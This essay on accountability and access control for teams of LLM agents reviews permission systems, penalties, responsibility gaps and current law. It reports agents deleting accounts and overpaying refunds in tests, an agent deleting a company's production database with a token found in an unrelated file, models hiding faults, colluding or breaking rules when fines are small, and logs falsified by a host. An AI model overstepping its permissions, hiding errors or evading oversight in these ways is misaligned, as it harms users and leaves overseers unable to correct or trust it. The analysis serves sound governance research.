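A team of agents can behave well even when nothing would stop it from behaving badly. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents behave separately from whether anything would stop them from behaving badly. The researchers work for Skilder, the company whose design they tested, and used a simulated authorization layer with invented customer data.

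Six models did customer-service tasks under different arrangements. In the simplest, the agent could see every tool from the start. In another, an orchestrator delegated to specialists, each with its own prompt and tools. In Skilder's design, the agent picks a role from a list, and a server gives it that role's tools and refuses calls to others. The bank's manager could also limit which roles appear on the list.

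In one task, a user claimed to have a manager's approval and pressed a support agent to delete other users' accounts. In another, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund from an agent whose limit was $500. The agent was supposed to pay nothing and refer the request to someone else. The table shows the share of 60 trials in which the agents behaved correctly and the share in which the system itself imposed the limit.

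| Arrangement | Refused the deletion | Deletion tools out of reach | Handled the refund correctly | Refund limit enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools visible | 58% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Full team of specialists | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Team restricted to support roles | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Skilder | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

In half of the deletion trials, the orchestrator in the full team of specialists delegated to the administrator, and in three of them a destructive call went through, so the team looks safe only if one counts its behaviour alone. Removing the administrator from the team eliminated this risk without Skilder's software. On the refund, the specialists behaved better than the agents using Skilder, although nothing would have prevented them from paying the full amount. Skilder's server never let a refund above 500 dollars through, which limited the size of the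 mistake, but in nine trials agents still paid a partial refund of 500 dollars that the customer had not agreed to.

Another task required agents to offer an extension and then a credit before paying a refund. When only instructions set this order, agents paid too early in 5 to 18 of 30 trials, depending on the arrangement. When software enforced the order, no agent paid too early, even if it could see every tool and had no separate role. The improvement therefore came from the enforcement, not from how Skilder packages roles.

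### Write, gate and execute

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) builds these limits into the software that runs the agents. When an agent starts, the software issues a token for each power in its grant, and the model sees only the tools that its tokens cover. When an agent creates another, the new agent's grant must lie within its parent's, and the software refuses a request that exceeds this limit instead of trimming it. The parent also lends the new agent part of its own budget of model calls, so it cannot gain computing power by creating helpers.

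L3M separates duties by a rule that Eisenach and colleagues call "write, gate, execute". It resembles a rule in computer security that a program can either write to a page of memory or run code from it, but not both. An agent may edit the script that builds a piece of software. A person then approves the script, and L3M stores a hash, a short fingerprint of its exact contents. An agent can run the script only while the fingerprint matches, so any later edit cancels the approval.

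For a payment, the case handler would write the order, the payment reviewer would approve its exact contents, and another agent would send it. If the case handler changed the account number after approval, the payment would stop. Jing uses a similar design and makes each approval valid only once, so the case handler could not reuse it for a second payment. In Jing's benchmark, this design reduced the success rate of attempted attacks from 98.3% to 30.8% on its own, and to 7.7% with a sandbox.

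The same approach can divide access to information. Eisenach and colleagues describe one agent that can read private files but has no network access, and another that can search the web but cannot read the files. The two can communicate only by message. If the private agent's messages have a fixed total length of $k$ bytes, they can reveal at most $8k$ bits of information about the files, however much the other agent sends. This assumes that the agents cannot signal each other in other ways, such as through the timing of their messages. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on total message length. A bank could use this division when an agent that handles client records needs a fact from the web.

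Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove statements about their code. They proved properties of many individual checks, but their argument that the checks protect the system as a whole is not a proof. Their theorems cover what a tool call can do, not whether the agent had a good reason to make it.

### The cost in usefulness

Strict limits can stop agents from doing legitimate work. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 computing tasks, with three attempts at each. Agents solved 41.7% of the tasks with a command line and no review, but 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects were reversible or bounded in advance. Jing's design blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks. On four ordinary customer-service tasks, agents using Skilder passed 198 of 240 trials, while agents that could see every tool passed 229. Almost all of that gap came from two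 models that struggled with the extra steps for choosing a role. The other four models passed 157 of 160 trials with Skilder and 159 without it.

Limits also interfere less with legitimate work when they fit the task closely. *SkillScope* (2026) examined skills (packages of instructions and tools for agents) that had more powers than they needed. Removing those powers outright substantially disrupted legitimate work. When the software instead blocked them until a task required and authorised them, agents could still complete all 249 test tasks. A bank could likewise let the case handler read a client's older records only when a complaint concerns an old payment.

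People may respond to strict limits by switching them off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated Codex users turn to Full Access or write rules that approve far too much. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. *AuthorityLens* counts two outcomes that a user gains by switching to Full Access and 279 that no longer involve a second party.

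OpenAI's compromise is to have a reviewer agent handle those requests. It denied 7 of the 720, and only 3 ended with a question to the user. Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. They say the reviewer does not guarantee security.

### What a count of parties leaves out

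Codex scores 1.467 whether the second party is a person or a model, because Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate party regardless of its independence or diligence. They supplied the approval decisions themselves, so their study does not test whether any reviewer would catch a mistake or whether a reviewer agent judges independently of the agent it checks. They acknowledge that people accept most permission requests. Jing cites a warning that agents may be able to approve their own requests by routing them through one another, but does not test collusion between agents.

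The averages also give every outcome equal weight. A bank would care more about a second signature on a £50,000 transfer than on a change of address, but both would raise its score by the same amount. Chen and colleagues describe equal weights as a convention and allow others to use different ones.

These objections limit the score's usefulness, but the bank can still use it to check whether the case handler is able to pay alone. The bank should know that before it tests anyone's judgement. But permissions alone would not have prevented the payment to the wrong client with the same surname, because both agents acted within theirs. Requiring a third approval would raise the bank's Authority Separation but might not catch that error.

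## The case that agents lack what makes human roles work

Permissions would not make a case handler check which of two clients with the same surname should receive the money. A human handler who is careless may lose a bonus or, after enough mistakes, the job, and one who confused two similar names last year will probably look twice. A payment reviewer who learned the work at another branch may question things that the case handler takes for granted. Sceptics argue that roles restrain people because of such incentives, memories of past mistakes and differences in training. If agents have none of these, a firm that copies its organisation chart onto a team of agents will not get the same restraint.

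### Consequences that fall on someone else

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that people make decisions knowing their employer can limit what they may do in future if they misuse their authority. An agent is under no such pressure when it acts. If it misuses its authority, engineers can retrain the model, restrict its tools or shut it down, which may prevent a repeat. But the consequences of the misuse fall on the people and firms around the agent, a mismatch that DeBardeleben calls "accountability asymmetry".

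Suppose an agent must fix a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that reveals the fault. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their professional standing. The agent may correctly predict that the change will hide a problem and make it anyway, if its deployment rewards finishing the job. Similarly, the bank's case handler may be able to predict that a wrong payment will lead to a complaint, but the complaint has no consequences for it.

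One objection is that we hold the makers and operators of autopilots and medical devices responsible, rather than the devices themselves, and could do the same for agents. DeBardeleben partly agrees. Liability gives the bank a reason to be careful, but it affects a particular payment only if it has led the bank to set up controls that work before the money leaves. DeBardeleben mostly recommends familiar controls, such as narrow permissions, independent approval and reversible operations. In practice, then, the argument supports dividing agents by permissions rather than relying on their roles.

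### Whether penalties can deter an agent

Firms could try to give agents something to lose. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list penalties that could take the place of fines and dismissals, including lower scores, the loss of tools and exclusion from a market. To deter an agent, a penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the rule. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this condition as

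$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $p$ is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, $S$ is the expected loss from the penalty and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from breaking the rule.

One study tested penalties in a simulated market where two companies sold the same two products. A language model told to maximise profit ran each company, and the two could collude by each taking one product. Without any rules, half of the runs showed severe collusion, and a written ban in the prompts did not reliably reduce it. When software monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of 90 runs. The models also received a notice about their standing in every round, so the fines may account for only part of the effect.

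Penalties achieved much less in *Guardrails Between Agents*, where Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) used a simulated town to test a protocol that two of them had designed. The town's ten agents, all running on a Grok model, could steal, set fire to buildings and intimidate one another. One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to create conflict. In the study where agents could report crimes from anywhere, Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

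The inequality explains part of this failure. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report had led to a penalty, the expected loss would have been about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points, less than the gain. A person who calculated this might have carried on too. But Anchor doesn't seem to have calculated this. It treated a report as more conflict, which is what its profile called for. In an earlier study, switching off the effects of influence had not clearly changed the amount of crime.

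A small penalty can reduce compliance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants told to watch costs. A regulation required them to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, but only 34% of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. A large and likely fine brought compliance back to 100%. People can react the same way. In a study of daycare centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price.

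These results suggest that a penalty deters an agent when it counts heavily against the goal in the agent's instructions. Fines influenced models that were trying to maximise profit, but Anchor's profile gave it no reason to avoid a penalty. An agent may also fail to respond to penalties as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and models in a game of voluntary contributions. When players could punish one another, people's final contributions rose by about twelve game tokens, while the models' fell slightly.

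The bank could tell its case handler to protect a score and deduct points for errors. DeBardeleben warns against giving agents a strong interest in their own survival, because they might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep their authority. A case handler that hid a wrong payment to protect its score would be worse than one with no score.

Penalties in training, by contrast, change the model itself. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation of pricing programs that learned by trial and error. As the penalty for charging more than the market average rose, collusion fell almost to zero. DeBardeleben would call this engineering feedback, since it gives the program no personal stake in its next decision. The bank may not care about that if the case handler behaves well, but it still has to find out whether the case handler also behaves well in cases the training didn't cover.

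A lasting record could give an agent something like a reputation, provided its operator cannot discard the record. Idowu and colleagues describe how a developer might change 1% of a penalised model's parameters and release it as a new version with a clean history. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) similarly concludes that reputation alone may fail to discipline agents in markets where a new identity is easy to obtain. A bank can track its own two agents, but it may know little about the history of another firm's agent. Someone also has to use the record. In the simulated town, signing and storing every action made no meaningful difference to crime when nothing acted on the information.

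Removing a permission is more reliable, because it works whether or not the agent wants to keep it. Merely threatening to remove it, like a fine, depends on the agent's motives. When the town's software refused all criminal actions, it blocked 341 attempts over 18 runs and no crime took place.

### Drift instead of self-interest

Employees also learn what their firm cares about, often without anyone writing it down. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that managers rely on this knowledge when they set goals, leave people to work and judge the results afterwards. A manager can ask a subordinate why something matters and correct a misunderstanding. An agent has no professional experience to draw on, and talking to it may not change how it behaves next time.

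Baum and colleagues still find the vocabulary of delegation useful, including authorised actions, reporting and limits. But they reject an assumption behind economists' principal-agent theory, that the agent has interests of its own and needs incentives to serve the principal. They replace it with misalignment and drift, meaning that an agent may have inherited or developed tendencies that diverge from what the principal wants, without pursuing any interest of its own.

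Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and appointments. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader considers supervising students a duty but never told the agent. A bonus or a fine would not help, because the agent gains nothing by neglecting the students.

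Baum and colleagues therefore want the principal to write down the reasons behind the task before the agent starts. Their "normative agenda" covers the purposes of the work, what the agent may do, which considerations matter when no rule applies, and when to hand a case to a person. The principal then looks for patterns across many actions and revises the agenda. The bank's manager might write that the case handler must confirm a second identifier when two clients have similar names. After a month, the manager might notice that clients who write short complaints receive less money, a pattern the manager could not have seen in any single case.

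This requires regular attention from the manager, and Baum and colleagues accept that a person would fail at it without support. They also leave the study of teams of several agents for later work.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, disagree about agents' interests. They cite evidence that agents acquire goals of their own and may pursue them secretly, so they would keep the economists' principal-agent theory for teams in which one agent supervises others. At the bank, a clearer agenda can correct drift, but an agent with a hidden goal might follow the agenda only where it expected someone to check. Comparing each payment request with the client's original complaint would help with both problems.

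### Why aligning each agent may not be enough

Suppose the bank's two agents are both well trained and have clear agendas. They could still behave irresponsibly as a team, according to *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that a team needs both aligned members and "agreement", meaning that its members understand one another and make decisions that fit together.

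Agents can fail as a group even when each does its own job well. Self-driving vehicles that receive the same warning to slow down may interpret it differently. When two agents plan together, the result can depend on which proposes a solution first. If one agent invents a fact and another accepts it, further exchanges can reinforce the error until it is hard to detect. Agents also tend to go along with a mistaken majority, even when some started with the right answer.

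At the bank, the case handler might mark a client as "verified" because the name matches the complaint. The payment reviewer might take the word to mean the account number matches too. The money would then go to the wrong person, even though both had followed their instructions.

Human teams also make mistakes like this, so this argument separates agents from people less sharply than the argument about careers. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models amplified errors that people tended to filter out, which suggests a difference of degree. They also reviewed ten representative systems, used for tasks ranging from software development to financial trading. All ten relied on prompts to coordinate their agents, and none had safeguards against attack.

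Hu and colleagues want guarantees for the team as a whole, such as a proven limit on how far its reasoning can drift from the facts. AI moderators would handle routine oversight, and people would deal with ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. Much of this is still a research programme. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying a whole team is hard, and suggest checking the agents' arguments instead of the models' inner workings. They don't test their design, so their case for the problem is stronger than their case for the solution. In the meantime, the bank could run both agents together on old complaints, including some from clients with the same surname, instead of testing each agent alone.

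### Principles adapted to machines

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, take a middle view. They write that an agent system "cannot simply adopt" the structure of the human organisation it imitates, partly because agents lack human experience and don't always keep to their roles over a long exchange. But they think organisation science can still help engineers who test its principles on machines. They call a principle constructive if a system performs better under it, on average over a set of tasks, than under a baseline principle. A payment reviewer would therefore have to improve the bank's results to justify its place in the team. The choice of measure matters, because a bank that counted only complaints closed might conclude it was better off without a reviewer.

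Some human principles carry over to agents in a different form. Organisations that stay safe in dangerous conditions pay close attention to possible failures and are reluctant to simplify. For coding agents, Xian and colleagues turn the attention to failure into a reward that is highest when the entire program runs successfully, and the reluctance to simplify into a requirement to execute a change before committing it.

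Many agents can also share one long-term memory, which has no exact human equivalent, so a bank could make one case-handling agent's experience available to all the others. Monitoring costs still rise as the system grows. Specialised agents are easier to monitor than general ones, but adapting them to new work costs more.

Software can also copy the form of a human rule without serving its purpose. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adapts a common management chart that records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. When the team loads, software checks that no more than one role is accountable. As written, that rule would also accept a team with no accountable role. Even when a team has one, a model fills that role and has nothing to lose if the job goes wrong.

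### What firms can do with agents but not with employees

Defenders of agent teams can reply that employers have powers over agents that they don't have over people, such as the power to test an agent repeatedly under identical conditions. An employee would remember the first test. Okamoto and colleagues put the same request to each model 25 times in every condition. Average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions predicted it.

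In the same tests, a user who pleaded an urgent deadline brought compliance down to 9% or less in all twelve models when the prompt stated the rule neutrally and mentioned a small fine. A bank that knew this could have a person handle urgent payments.

Having a career doesn't always make people behave better, either. Earlier studies found that career and financial incentives moved human auditors towards their clients' positions. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), models almost never moved towards the figure management wanted. When a client hinted at a job, eight of the nine models escalated the matter. An agent without a career has little to gain from a job offer, though the comparison is indirect because the pressure was milder than in the classic experiments on people.

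Firms can also record far more of an agent's work than of an employee's. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations and found that the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning in 96% of them, so a reader would have had a good chance of noticing the violation. But whoever controls a log can falsify it. In another of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulations, the organisation hosting the system deleted its own agents' crimes from the log. All 42 complaints about those crimes failed, and all 55 of the host's false reports against innocent agents succeeded. When every organisation checked the records for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.

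Because the case handlers are copies of one model, the bank can correct an instruction once and update them all, instead of retraining its staff one by one. But a bad instruction spreads just as fast, and the copies may share mistakes that a varied group of colleagues would catch.

DeBardeleben accepts much of this reply, and suggests that a modest model with tight limits may be safer than a stronger one with direct access and poor logs. The sceptical case is therefore weak where software enforces a team's limits, but much stronger where the bank relies on job titles or where a decision takes judgement that permissions cannot supply. The table lists what supports a human role and what might replace that support for an agent.

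| What supports a human role | Do agents have it? | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A career and income to protect | No. A penalty matters only if it affects the agent's goal. | Software that refuses harmful actions |
| A reputation | Partly. An operator may be able to discard the record. | An identity tied to a verified firm |
| Legal exposure | No. It falls on people and firms. | Controls that the liable firm applies before the agent acts |
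| Memory of past cases | Only if the system stores them and supplies them to the agent | A shared case file, and tests based on old mistakes |
| Unwritten knowledge of what the firm values | Not reliably | A written agenda that a person revises after looking for patterns |
| Colleagues who think differently | Often not, if the agents run on one model | Reviewers with different models and separate information, or a person |
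| Willingness to question a bad request | It depends on the model and the pressure. | Repeated testing, and rules that send urgent or unclear cases to a person |

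## The case that only people and firms can be held responsible

When the bank pays the wrong client, someone has to send the right client the money, explain the mistake and perhaps accept a penalty. The bank's agents have no money of their own and, as the sceptics argue, nothing to lose. Supporters of the fourth position conclude that a firm may assign tasks to agents, but only a person or a legal entity such as a company can be blamed, punished or made to pay compensation.

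Compensation requires assets that a court can reach, and a bank has them. Punishment requires someone a penalty would make worse off. Blame requires someone who could have understood the reasons against an act and acted on those reasons, so it is the hardest of the three to assign to anything except a person.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) trace some of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step. Moral philosophers since Kant have used it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral laws, and they treat that capacity as the basis of responsibility. Current AI systems are autonomous only in the engineers' sense. Saying "the agent decided" therefore doesn't settle who is responsible, because people set the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

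Most members of an expert panel took a similar view in September 2026, when MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked them about the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% of the 29 experts who responded agreed and 17% disagreed. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman warned that talk of agents deciding makes it easier for firms and governments to "launder responsibility". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not rule out treating agents as decision makers unless the stakes are high.

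Besides the opinions of a panel like this, there is some evidence about what managers do. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, studied more than 1,200 managers. When the AI was presented as an employee, the managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. This is a problem for firms that want to run agent teams like organisations, because the language of jobs and colleagues may itself make people less careful.

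### Many hands

Finding the responsible person was already difficult before AI. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common answers. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores that this person may have known nothing about the decision. Blaming everyone in the group, or only the group as a whole, ignores how much individual contributions differ.

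Thompson's own answer was to judge each person separately. Officials are responsible if what they did or failed to do was a cause of the outcome, and if they did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. They remain responsible even if someone else would have done the same thing. By this test, the bank's manager is not to blame for the surname error just for being in charge, but may be to blame for launching the agents without a second identifier despite knowing that clients share surnames.

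Several people and firms can contribute to the harm a single agent does. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes how the car rental platform PocketOS lost its production database and its backups in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a coding agent a routine task in a test environment. The agent found that its credentials didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had deployed the agent, Cursor had made it, Anthropic had made the model and Railway hosted the data. Each could point to something that another might have done differently.

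Splitting the work among several agents makes this worse mainly when it brings in more people or firms. If the same bank employees write the prompts for the case handler and the payment reviewer, the second agent adds few people. If the bank buys the two agents from different vendors, each comes with its own engineers and contract. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026) also points out that causal responsibility for a series of decisions is hard to identify when AI systems supervise other AI systems. Strict permissions can help. If the case handler cannot make payments, the bank knows after a wrong payment that something must have gone wrong at the approval step too.

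### Gaps in responsibility

Thompson assumed that the responsible people existed but were hard to identify. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody may be responsible. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable in principle to predict its behaviour, and Matthias thought it would then be unjust to blame them. In his view, society would have to give up such machines or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

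Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. The model behind an agent usually stays fixed between updates, but the agent's behaviour still depends on the text it reads, and much of that text comes from other agents. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several unpredictable agents work together. In this respect, dividing work among agents widens the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

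But the bank can foresee that errors of this kind will happen without predicting a particular one. It can limit the size of payments, or decide not to use agents for them. The law has also dealt with unpredictable creatures before. A group at Harvard, whose proposal SmarterArticles reports, would classify AI agents as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, and hold whoever controls an agent liable. Such a rule could get the client's money back even if nobody foresaw the mistake, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone deserves blame.

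In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci therefore divided the responsibility gap into four. The table applies their distinctions to teams of agents.

| Gap | What is missing | What splitting the work can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Widen the gap, if many designers each make a mistake too small to deserve much blame |
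| Moral accountability | People who can explain and reflect on their own part | Widen it if the manager sees only the final result, or narrow it if readable messages record each handover |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | Widen it if a public agency buys agents from contractors who keep their workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to meet them before harm occurs | Widen it if every agent has a team to look after it but the handovers have none |

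Closing one gap can leave the others open. Even if the bank compensates the client promptly, its manager may be unable to explain why two agents approved the wrong account. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as a remedy. It requires that the system respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and that at least one person involved in designing or using it understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

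An agent team could fail the second condition even with an expert for each agent. In the bank's mix-up over the word "verified", one employee might know what the case handler means by it, and another might know how the payment reviewer interprets it. Unless someone knows both, nobody understands the system well enough to foresee the error.

A 2026 article in the journal *Digital Society* calls the cumulative effect a "responsibility cascade", which SmarterArticles summarizes as moral responsibility being lost over the steps of an agentic workflow. The article offers a conceptual framework, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. A long workflow also doesn't have to lose responsibility at every step. If an employee has the job of testing how both agents use "verified", and the time to do it, that employee is responsible for the handover.

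### The person who takes the blame

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared the human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator serves as a moral crumple zone by taking the blame as the person closest to the technology, which protects the technology's reputation.

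One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room indicated that a valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was closed, but it was stuck open. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose automation had left them little practice for such conditions. In both cases, much of the public blame fell on the operators' mistakes, and less on the design that had put them in that position.

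Some office workers are already in a similar position. SmarterArticles describes an interview study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some of these jobs, the AI system made a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. The researchers call such workers "explainers-of-record". They had to answer for decisions they could not change, and sometimes had no way to register an exception, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. The sample was small and not chosen to be representative, but a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology found workers defending AI decisions in much the same way.

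Dividing work among agents can concentrate blame on fewer people, and the bank's manager may be the only one left to blame. The manager also sees a request that has already passed a check, which makes it harder to justify holding up the payment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to carry it.

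People may not notice how little they decided. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 practitioners of causal inference a policy question to analyse with an AI coding agent. For each of several analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The practitioners went with the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. The bank therefore can't find out whether a manager controlled a decision just by asking the manager.

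### Could the team itself be responsible?

The most serious philosophical challenge to this position comes from *Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011), which argues that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right, with views that are not simply those of its members. Suppose the bank uses three reviewer agents and will refund a fee only if it charged the fee by mistake and has not already refunded it.

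| | Was the fee a mistake? | Is it still unrefunded? | Should the bank pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reviewers vote on whether to pay, the bank doesn't pay. If they instead vote on the two questions and software applies the policy to the answers, the bank pays, even though two of the three reviewers would have refused. In that sense, the decision is the team's rather than that of most of its members.

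List and Pettit think an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options with the evidence it has, and has control over which one it takes. They argue that companies can meet these conditions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively extends the argument to AI systems, which are also nonhuman agents. Some could in principle become responsible moral agents with limited rights and a legal personality, as companies have. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to another party.

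Part of this argument supports the position it challenges. Anyone who says that a bank can deserve blame, and not just pay damages, needs a reason to think a company is more than a collection of employees. List and Pettit give one, and it may also apply to a team of AI agents.

The voting example shows only that a team's decision can differ from its members' decisions. A person at the bank chose the voting rule, could have foreseen that it would sometimes override most of the reviewers, and can answer for that choice. It is also unclear whether current agents understand moral reasons or only write what people who understand such reasons would write.

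Companies also have practical advantages. They own assets, courts can fine them, and their directors can change how they operate. The bank could set money aside for its agent team's mistakes or insure against them, but the bank or its insurer would then be paying. Making the team a legal person might even harm clients, if it let the bank leave their claims with an entity that had little money. List's condition about transferring liability guards against this, and for now, like the fourth position, it leaves liability with a person or firm that has agreed to pay.

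### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws and frameworks makes an AI agent responsible for harm. They differ in which people and firms they hold responsible, and most have little on cases involving several agents.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, which use them professionally. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them and being aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, deployers must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months and suspend use if they find a serious risk. The deployer itself owes these duties, and it wouldn't meet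 them by just naming an employee who lacks the authority to intervene.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that assessed people's creditworthiness would be high-risk, but the bank's compensation team probably wouldn't be, since refunds are not among the listed uses.

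Both articles refer to an "AI system" and don't explain how to divide oversight among the agents within it. The Act does require a second person in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. Two people must normally confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. This separates duties between people, so a reviewer agent would not count as one of the two. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, and the 2026 regulation allows fines for breaching this duty. The same regulation lists agentic AI under "emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

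The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It is the most useful of the four measures for harm that involves several agents, because the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and a victim can claim the full amount from any liable firm. The firms then divide the cost among themselves. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely.

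But the directive covers individuals only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. A client whose refund went astray has lost money, so the claim would have to rest on other grounds, such as the client's contract with the bank. PocketOS could not have used the directive either, because it is a company and lost business data. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but, as Medsker and Virmani note, has withdrawn it.

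California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is narrower. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the bank were sued there, it couldn't use the defense that the payment reviewer had acted on its own, but it could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that another firm was partly at fault. The law doesn't decide how the bank, the agent's vendor and the model's developer should divide the loss.

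Singapore's framework for agentic AI is guidance and creates no new liability. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, announced it on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and a revised version followed in May. There, IMDA states that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. It recommends that firms divide duties among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, and use contracts to settle what outside suppliers owe them. It also recommends that a person approve irreversible acts, including payments.

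The framework gives far more guidance on teams of agents than the three laws do. IMDA describes how agents can misunderstand or work against each other, as when a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly and a revenue agent blocks the refunds. It recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If the bank tied the case handler to an orchestrator, it would also have to tie the orchestrator to a person or department, because otherwise the record would only lead from one agent to another.

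Agents that belong to different organisations are harder still to deal with. Australia's government commissioned a report on them, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). To use any of these rules, a victim also has to find out whose agent did what. Srinivasan (2026), writing for a law journal at Berkeley, argues that this requires records built into the infrastructure, because exchanges between agents are typically opaque and unlogged. The US standards agency NIST has made agent identity a research priority.

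### One named owner for each agent

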